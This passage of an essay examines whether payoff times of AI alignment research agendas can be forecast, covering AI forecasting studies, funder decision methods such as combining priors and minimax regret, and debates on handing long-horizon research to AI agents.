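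The system has two further limits that matter for alignment. It links concepts that already have names, whereas a theory of agency may need concepts that nobody has yet. It also uses a language model released in 2024, which must have learned some biology from after 1990. Besold and colleagues gave the model only text from papers published before the cut-off and think a leak of later knowledge very unlikely, but they can't rule one out. Laboratory tests are less exposed to this problem. Biologists picked three of the system's predictions to test, and experiments supported two.

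Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) did similar work on quantum computing in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*. Given one pair of concepts that researchers later connected and one that they did not, their model scores the first pair higher about 95% of the time, even when forecasting five years ahead. As with Shi and Evans's random combinations, this is an easy test. Maillart and colleagues also stress that they forecast conditions that come before a breakthrough, not the breakthrough itself.

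General-purpose AI models do worse at predicting whether and when something will happen. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, since superseded, on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, the models were right only 45% to 53% of the time, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

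The models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by an average of nine and a half months for GPT-5.4. This is partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the questions. Every advance on the list had happened by March 2026, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, who would expect some such projects to take ten years, would look too pessimistic about the ones that had succeeded. Being late by a similar factor on every question would do little harm to a ranking, but the models' near-chance answers to the yes-or-no questions suggest that they could not separate likely advances from unlikely ones.

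### What sceptics answer

An unforeseen idea can overturn any ranking, as happened with Hilbert's three problems, so sceptics can accept the arithmetic and still deny that it describes preparadigmatic research. But such an idea has to be fairly likely before it changes the odds much. Suppose ideas that would immediately complete the theory of agency arrive at a rate of 5% a year, on top of ordinary progress. The theory's hazard rate doubles to 10% a year, and the monitor's chance of coming first falls from 80% to 67%. The two agendas would be level only if such ideas arrived at 15% a year, and nothing in the history of the field suggests that they do. A young field's history is admittedly a poor guide to its surprises, but then nobody has grounds for thinking that the surprises favour the theory.

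The objection to counting steps is harder to answer. In a preparadigmatic agenda, people often don't know what the steps are, and the agendas with the fewest listed steps may simply be the least understood. Wentworth's private estimate for his plan had only two stages, while a team building a monitor could easily list eight tasks. A forecaster who took both lists at face value and assumed the steps were equally long on average would give his plan a 98% chance of finishing first. If his plan needed 16 steps, 14 of them not yet identified, the monitor would finish first 95% of the time.

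Counting therefore works only where people already know the route, and there a date might be possible too. Elsewhere, it is better to ask whether anyone has completed a similar step. People have often turned working techniques into products, but they have rarely produced a general theory of something as loosely defined as agency. Nobody knows how often others tried to produce one and gave up.

An agenda with a vague goal, such as "to improve our understanding of agents", will seem to pay off sooner than one with a precise goal, because almost any result would count. A similar problem arises in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), which compares AI models' research forecasts with later papers. One model's forecasts matched later work more often but were also broader, and the comparison could not show how much of its success came from foresight.

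Sceptics also suspect that a ranking mostly reflects which research is familiar. A forecaster may expect monitors sooner because she has seen many of them. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in a method that trains AI to propose research resembling what people publish next. A model trained this way will drift towards mainstream directions, and the merit of an idea that anticipates a paradigm shift "is invisible until the field reorganizes around" it.

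Familiarity can help in ranking agendas, because familiar methods often have tests, tools and people who know how to use them, and these bring useful results sooner. In 2023, a forecaster who ranked interpretability methods by familiarity would have done better than one who shared the excitement about sparse autoencoders.

Familiarity can produce a correct ranking without any knowledge behind it. Suppose an engineer knows monitors well and habitually halves her estimate of how long they take. With a typical error of a factor of three, she puts the monitor ahead of the theory 91% of the time. A theorist who does the same for theories gets the order right 67% of the time. The engineer knows no more than the theorist, but her record would look excellent until she had to judge an unfamiliar agenda that was about to succeed. Comparing judges from rival schools would help expose this bias. If an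 engineer and a theorist both put the monitor first, familiarity can't explain why they agree.

### The argument from AI timelines

People who rank agendas sometimes accuse sceptics about payoff forecasts of inconsistency, because many of those sceptics have AI timelines. They argue that progress in AI also comes from research, with its own surprises and heavy tails, so anyone who forecasts when AI will reach human level should accept that others can forecast progress in making it safe.

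Forecasters of AI progress have some track record. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the researchers' central estimates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The only outcome outside their 90% intervals was that AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gives the researchers a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

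The record is weaker for harder milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, the year after the survey. The wording of a question also matters. AI Impacts (2017) found modest evidence that people give later dates for AI milestones when asked how likely a milestone is by a certain year than when asked for the year by which it will have a certain probability. A ranking can avoid this error too, if the forecaster asks about every agenda in the same way.

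The comparison between AI progress and safety progress fails because AI progress has milestones that anyone can check and inputs, such as computing power, that have grown steadily for years, while much of alignment has neither. Albright suggested that forecasts about computers did so well because the trends in their capability and cost were already visible in 1967. Mullins's figures likewise show that forecasters who extended a trend were right three times as often as experts who gave an opinion. A sceptic can consistently extend a trend in AI capabilities and decline to predict when a theory of agency will arrive, since nobody has a trend to extend for that. She can't so easily decline to forecast an agenda with measurable progress, such as finding jailbreaks.

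Another version of the argument starts from our ignorance of when breakthroughs will come. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew in 1903. If such cases show that transformative AI could arrive sooner than experts expect, they also show that a breakthrough in alignment could. That seems right, but it supports only a wide distribution over possible dates, so it can't justify short AI timelines either. AI researchers have pursued human-level AI for about 70 years, so the formula s/(t + s) gives a chance of 2/72, or about 3%, that they will succeed in the next two. For a theory of agency, which people have pursued seriously for about 13 years, it gives 2/15, or 13%, though the formula is too generous to young fields, as its proponents warn. Anyone who thinks human-level AI is likely within two years must be relying on other evidence about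 AI, which may have no counterpart in alignment.

AI forecasts can help rank agendas, even for someone who would never use them to predict when a theory will arrive. An agenda that needs a model stronger than any that exists cannot succeed until somebody builds one, so a forecast of when that will happen gives the earliest date the agenda could succeed. If AI agents are about to take over most research that has a reliable test, agendas with such tests should move up the ranking. This reason for moving them up is as reliable as the forecast about AI behind it, and that forecast is usually easier to check than one about alignment.

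## Do decisions need a payoff estimate even when it is mostly noise?

Even with a correct ranking of research agendas, a funder must still decide whether the top one is likely enough to succeed to deserve the money. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) make this point about national security, where an official can recommend the plan with the best chances without saying how good those chances are. Someone choosing between alignment research and a job campaigning to slow AI down has the same problem, because the ranking covers only research.

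The second reply to the sceptics is that anyone who funds or joins an agenda to meet a deadline is already betting on when it will pay off. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, writes that "our actions will always imply credences, even if we don't consciously hold them" (a credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability). Writing the estimate down at least lets other people find its mistakes.

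When experts won't give an estimate, people who know less have to make one. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that some experts feel a number would convey more precision than they have. But decision-makers must then guess how strong the evidence is, and if they guess wrong, the experts have failed them.

### What a choice reveals

Every choice implies an estimate only in a weak sense. Suppose a funder with a three-year deadline must choose between the monitor, with an average payoff time of 5 years, and the theory of agency. The monitor has a 45% chance of arriving in time. If the funder thinks a finished theory would be worth ten times as much, funding the theory makes sense as long as its chance of arriving in time is above 4.5%. Any average payoff time up to 65 years meets that condition, so an observer who saw only the grant would learn almost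 nothing about when the funder expects the theory to arrive.

Many choices reveal even less about when people expect a payoff, because they rest partly on other grounds. DeepMind's interpretability team tries to pick problems that suit its comparative advantage. A mathematician who would be very bad at building monitors may sensibly work on theory while expecting it to take a century, and choosing to study agency out of curiosity implies nothing about payoff times. The reply works only against people who justify their choice by a deadline. They are most of the people this question concerns, but they need only a reason to think the chance of a payoff by then is above some minimum, which is much easier to give than a predicted date.

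Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person must have an exact probability in mind. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, uses a pair of bets to argue that she must. Suppose someone thinks an agenda has somewhere between a 10% and 80% chance of paying off within three years, and has no more exact estimate. A bookmaker offers a bet that wins her $15 if the agenda fails to pay off by then and loses her $10 if it does. He then immediately offers the reverse bet, which wins her $15 if the agenda pays off and loses her $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but her beliefs don't require her to take either, so she could turn down both and miss that profit.

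Masrani, among others, rejects the idea that people must either assign probabilities or be open to losses of this kind (*The Credence Assumption*). The person in Elga's example could also notice that the two bets together are a good deal without settling on a probability. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, asks whether we should sometimes refuse to say that one outcome is more likely than another, less likely, or equally likely. The dispute matters less in practice than it may seem. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and getting the answer 0.50496847. Nearly everyone would find that silly, so he thinks the only remaining question is how imprecise a belief should be.

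A funder can often decide using only a range. If she thinks a theory has a 5% to 25% chance of paying off, and would fund it at anything above 4.5%, she can fund it without a more precise estimate. If she needs at least 15%, she has to narrow the range or decide on other grounds.

### Combining a prior with a leader's claim

Funders usually already have an estimate, and it tends to come from the person asking for money. Believing it outright would be naive, but ignoring it would discard whatever the applicant knows. The standard method is to start from a prior, which is what the funder would have believed before hearing the estimate, and move it towards the estimate by an amount that depends on how reliable each is.

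Say the funder's prior for an agenda has a median payoff time of 10 years and is uncertain by a factor of 3. The agenda's leader says 2 years, and claims like this one are typically wrong by a factor of 5. Because these errors multiply the true time instead of adding to it, the calculation uses logarithms. Each figure gets a weight of one divided by the square of its typical error:

prior's weight = 1/(ln 3)² = 0.83

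leader's weight = 1/(ln 5)² = 0.39

ln(combined median) = (0.83 × ln 10 + 0.39 × ln 2)/(0.83 + 0.39) = 1.79

The combined median is e^1.79, or about 6 years, and is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. The funder's estimate has dropped considerably from 10 years, but it is still three times the leader's.

If the hazard rate is constant, an agenda with a median payoff time of m years has a 1 − 2^(−t/m) chance of paying off within t years. The chance of paying off within three years is 19% using the prior, 29% using the combined estimate and 65% using the leader's estimate alone.

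These figures are calculated as if the funder knew the median. If she also averages over her uncertainty about it, the 19% rises to 25% and the 29% to 34%, because over three years the chance that the agenda is much faster than she thinks raises the figures more than the chance that it is much slower lowers them.

The method's accuracy depends on the two error factors. No one has measured how far alignment leaders' claims tend to miss, and the few forecasts on record suggest that published forecasts tend to be optimistic. If leaders typically name a third of the true time, the funder should treat "2 years" as 6 before combining it with the prior. The combined median is then about 8.5 years, and the chance of a payoff within three years is 22%, barely higher than under the prior alone.

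Several leaders who agree can be much more persuasive than one, if their errors are independent. If four leaders each said 2 years, the combined median would fall to 3.5 years and the chance would rise to 45%. But leaders from the same research group have usually read the same papers and share the same hopes, so their agreement may count for little more than one opinion.

### When the estimate changes the choice

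Whether this matters depends on what else the funder could do with the money. The table assumes she could fund another project whose success would be equally valuable and whose chance of paying off within three years she knows.

| Chance offered by the other project | Using the prior (19%) | Using the combined estimate (29%) | Believing the leader (65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fund the agenda | Fund the agenda | Fund the agenda |
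| 25% | Fund the other | Fund the agenda | Fund the agenda |
| 40% | Fund the other | Fund the other | Fund the agenda |
| 80% | Fund the other | Fund the other | Fund the other |

The leader's estimate makes no difference at 10% or 80%, so the funder doesn't need to ask for it. At 25%, a noisy estimate is worth having because using it properly changes the decision. At 40%, the estimate does harm if the funder takes it at face value and has no effect if she discounts it, unless the leader claims a median payoff time of seven months or less, which would change a sensible funder's mind.

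If success on the agenda were worth twice as much as success on the other project, the agenda would need only half the chance of success to have the same expected value. Differences in value between agendas can easily be larger than the differences in probability that people argue about, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

### Ways to avoid estimating

A funder who distrusts all payoff estimates can spread her money over several agendas. If each agenda's chance of success grows with the square root of its funding, the first dollars do the most good. If one of two such agendas also gains twice as much as the other from the same money, the ideal split gives the better agenda four-fifths of the budget. A funder who can't tell which is better and gives each half still achieves 95% of the ideal result, compared with 89% if she put everything into the better agenda and 45% if she put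 everything into the worse one.

Spreading money across agendas is therefore an alternative to estimating their payoffs, at least for a funder with a large budget and agendas with diminishing returns. It helps an individual researcher less, because she has only one career. The funder must also choose which agendas to include, since there are far more than anyone could pay for. A funder who has a deadline and drops the agendas that seem hopelessly slow has made a rough payoff estimate for each one dropped.

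A funder can also support an agenda in stages and review it on set dates. She can then begin without much confidence, but at the review she has to know whether the lack of a payoff is bad news. If she starts out thinking that the leader's median of 2 years and a median of 10 years are equally likely to be right, two years without a payoff lowers the chance that the leader was right only to 36%. She would learn more from an intermediate result. If a leader who was right would have an 80% chance of reaching some milestone by the review, and one who was wrong would have a 20% chance, then missing it cuts the chance that the leader was right from 50% to 20%. She still needs an estimate, because somebody has to forecast when the milestone is due, but that estimate is narrower and easier to test.

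Anthropic did something similar with its jailbreak goal. It recorded a date and "moderate confidence", and explained that it had a technical path it expected to work but that progress on a research problem may be hard to predict. Anyone reviewing the goal could have criticised the path, the date or the planned comparison with the bug bounty.

Some people prefer work that would be useful whenever transformative AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) observes that people who do direct work aimed at short timelines also build a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. This is a good reason to choose such work, but work that is useful on every timeline must be useful on the shortest ones, so choosing it on those grounds requires a forecast that it will pay off soon. That forecast sets only a latest date for the payoff,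 so it is easier to defend than a forecast of the exact date.

Methods for decisions under deep uncertainty are meant for cases in which nobody can agree on the probabilities. One of them is minimax regret. For each scenario, the regret of an option is the gap between its result and the best result available in that scenario, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here are some invented values for the monitor and the theory:

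| | AI arrives in 3 years | AI arrives in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the monitor | 10 | 12 |
| Fund the theory | 0 | 30 |

The monitor's largest regret is 18, if AI takes 20 years. The theory's is 10, if AI takes three, so the rule of minimising the largest regret picks the theory. It does so even if a funder is 95% sure that AI will arrive in three years, which gives the monitor an expected value of about 10 and the theory 1.5. A funder maximising expected value would choose the theory only if she thought there was more than a 36% chance that AI would take 20 years. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the mistakes people make.

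Minimax regret removes the need for a probability over AI timelines, but it still requires a payoff estimate. The 0 in the table is based on the estimate that the theory won't be ready in three years. If the funder thought it had a 20% chance of being ready and would then be worth 30, the entry would be 6.

### Long-horizon research when AI may come soon

That zero may also be wrong because AI could continue work that people leave unfinished. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that if capable AI researchers arrive before the most dangerous systems do, people could direct them to continue an existing agenda. How well people can direct them depends on how well people already understand the research, so partial progress is valuable even on work that people alone would need decades to finish. Without that early work, we would have to rely more on the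 AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, and less to interpretability, which may be useful soon anyway. The argument does not depend on long timelines being likely.

Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, accepted the basic idea but pointed out that it changes what researchers should do. AI agents have to work on the agenda, and a company's leaders, or agents they trust, will decide whether that happens. If the leaders don't respect the agenda, the early work will probably be wasted, so its supporters should concentrate on credibility and on a theory of change that many people accept. They should also prepare to supervise AI agents, which requires credentials and good relations with the companies that hire supervisors, and leave engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy. He noted that some of this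 advice conflicts, because an engineering-heavy project may be what earns credibility.

John Wentworth, whose own agenda is one of those at issue, thought Jurkovic was wrong about who decides. He argued that no company has a large lead and that the best models soon become available to the public, so outsiders can prompt them to work on whatever they like. He concluded that researchers should learn to use AI researchers well instead of trying to win over company leaders. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies have more computing power and would turn more of it to their own research once AI could do research. Wentworth replied that only one company had to keep selling access, and he doubted that computing power would limit alignment research anyway. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, suggested that companies might withdraw public access once models became very useful for cyberwarfare, or sell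 it only to large customers. If progress sped up enough, a lag of 90 days might be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models released four years apart.

Part of this dispute is about facts that companies could publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development, and proposes that the public be able to see how much AI research is done by AI and how companies allocate their computing power. If nearly all of that power went to making models more capable, Teixeira's worry would look well founded.

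Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, granted that AI research agents would probably gain something from inheriting unfinished human work on decision theory. But he thought short timelines cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by "probably a factor of 10". He argued that theory takes time away from monitoring, testing today's models and policy, and that the early work might be misguided and pass bad ideas on to the agents. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since the argument gives people who have already invested in theory a reason to continue.

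He gave no calculation for the factor of 10, but a simple model produces it. Suppose an agenda needs 20 years of human work, and AI agents can do the same work ten times as fast. If people put in three years before handing it over, the agents finish in 1.7 years instead of 2. The three years of human work save 3.6 months, a tenth of the time spent. The early work would be worth even less as labour if the agents were faster.

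But Nesov's case is about judgement, which the model leaves out. If early human work makes the difference between agents that study the right question and agents that confidently study the wrong one, it could be worth far more than the labour it saves. The closest evidence is mixed. When Anthropic's automated researchers worked on measurable faults, those that started from human ideas did no better than those that started from their own, but they had a score that showed when they were wrong. Agents building a theory of agency would have no such score, so human guidance might matter much more, and people would also find it much harder to tell whether the agents had gone wrong. One commenter concluded that the most valuable early work is to find a way to verify an approach and to gather evidence about whether it can ever succeed.

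If Nesov is right about judgement, the early work probably also has sharply diminishing returns. A clear statement of the problem, the known dead ends and a test for success might supply most of the guidance, and a hundred more papers might add little. That would justify keeping a few good people on each long-horizon agenda, but wouldn't by itself justify expanding the field. Some work is an exception because AI can't shorten the time it takes. A commenter gives the example of ageing research, which takes decades of data collection, so starting early gives a future AI more to work with.

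The handover argument replaces one payoff estimate with two others. A researcher who relies on it has to believe that AI agents will become good at theoretical research before AI becomes dangerous, and that the interval will be long enough for them to finish the theory. In the example, an interval of one year would leave the theory unfinished whether or not people had started it. Even after a tenfold discount, someone who thinks a theory of agency would be worth 20 times as much as a better monitor could still prefer the theory, if the two were otherwise equally likely to succeed.

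### Whether work counts for more if AI comes soon

A short timeline may leave too little time for a piece of work, but the same work may also do more good in some timelines than in others, and this can reverse a choice. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036, when the degree would stop mattering.

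If she assumes transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equal five years at 1.4 times the effect with it. When tlevin uses a probability distribution for the date instead, the degree barely wins. He then replaces the date of AI with the dates when people will make the most important decisions about it. Using rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he places 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. Leaving out the last period, which the degree doesn't affect, gives her a score of 60 without the degree and 1.4 × 45 = 63 with it.

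Finally, tlevin adjusts for leverage, meaning how much difference a given effort makes. He cites Greenblatt for two reasons to think leverage is higher if AI comes soon. Fewer people will be working on the problem, and those who are can target their work better because they already know roughly which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. He counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–36, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The degree now scores clearly lower, at 60 to 87.

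He concedes that the multipliers may be totally wrong, since he adapted them crudely from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question. But in his example, the degree is the worse choice whenever work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the next eight years. She only needs to know whether the right figure is above 1.2, so the argument should be about that rather than whether it is 2 or 5.

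He thinks long-horizon research does worse than the degree on these grounds. The degree stays useful in many futures, but researchers working on a distant AI have to guess what it will be like, and more people will be available to do that research later.

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, at the research group Forethought, doubt that short timelines have more leverage in general. They compare three scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date would give people worried about AI more time to gather money, researchers and understanding. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. But more governments and philanthropists will also be working on the problem by then, so fewer great opportunities may be left.

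They think others have neglected the fact that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value of a future without a takeover. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of that future by multiplying four probabilities: that a tiny group does not seize power, that no other catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values have influence, and that those people avoid serious mistakes in working out what they value and in bargaining with others.

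| AI research fully automated by the end of | Value of the future without takeover, Taylor | Value of the future without takeover, MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both put the highest value on the 2035 scenario. A sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and a late one makes it more likely that authoritarian governments, especially China's, will control much of the future. By Taylor's figures, a researcher should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if she could cut takeover risk by at least 29% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. By MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54%.

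They find this plausible for experienced researchers who can start at once. They think funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and because a slower transition might let funders hire large numbers of AI researchers. For work on improving the future in other ways, they tentatively favour 2045. So a foundation could have good reason to fund an agenda that needs six years, even if it is a poor choice for a researcher who is ready now.

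The numbers are guesses, as Forethought says. MacAskill and Taylor admit that on another day they could easily have estimated the highest value for the shortest timeline, and they consider the general point about the value of the future more important than the figures. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 she gives. The error doesn't change the order, but it is a small example of the benefit claimed for explicit estimates, since a reader could not have found it in a vague remark that 2045 looked worse.

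If their guesses can be combined with tlevin's, his conclusion still holds. Dividing his multiplier of 3 by 1.29 or 1.54 gives about 2, which is well above 1.2.

### The charge that estimating does harm

Critics argue that payoff estimates are harmful as well as useless. If funders ask for dates, researchers will choose work with predictable timelines, and the field will lose the open-ended research that Ngo and others think produces the most important breakthroughs. An agenda whose leader can name a milestone for next March looks better managed than one whose leader can't, even if the second is worth far more.

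Uncertainty about when an agenda will pay off shouldn't by itself count against it when the deadline is short. If the median time to payoff is known to be exactly 10 years, the agenda has a 19% chance of paying off within three years. Uncertainty about the median by a factor of 3 raises that to 25%. People may still mark down a vague agenda, because they treat "I can't give a date" as if it meant "not in time".

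Friedman and colleagues ran survey experiments on national security professionals. Decision makers who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received them in words, and more willing to gather further information. When the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, particularly among those who were bad at estimating. If research funding works the same way, asking leaders for numbers will produce some badly overconfident claims, and showing those numbers to funders will make them more cautious. That caution would help protect funders from exaggerated claims, but it could also lead them to reject long shots that deserve support. This evidence is only suggestive, because security professionals aren't grant-makers.

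Payoff estimates also do harm when funders use them to choose between agendas. *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* (MichaelA, 2020) discusses the drawbacks of a practice common among effective altruists and rationalists. One well-known drawback is the optimiser's curse: the option that looks best is often the one whose estimate is most wrong. If 20 agendas all had a true median of 10 years, and their leaders' claims were typically off by a factor of 5 in either direction, the most optimistic leader would typically claim about six months. A funder who backed the earliest date would be rewarding the largest underestimate. Combining that claim with the prior would raise it to about four years, which is closer to 10 but still too early.

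A funder can limit the harm by asking for payoff dates only where they can be checked, and setting aside part of the budget for work that doesn't need one. Anthropic's interpretability team has done something like this. Lindsey lists basic science of how models think and generalise among the team's current directions, alongside the monitoring and investigations it expects to be useful soon. To decide how much to set aside, a funder has to judge how valuable undated work is as a whole, but doesn't have to forecast each project.

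Declining to estimate has its own bias. In the same interview, Ord says it is a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as before. A field that refused to discuss payoff times would still distribute its money and people, probably to the agendas that already had them.
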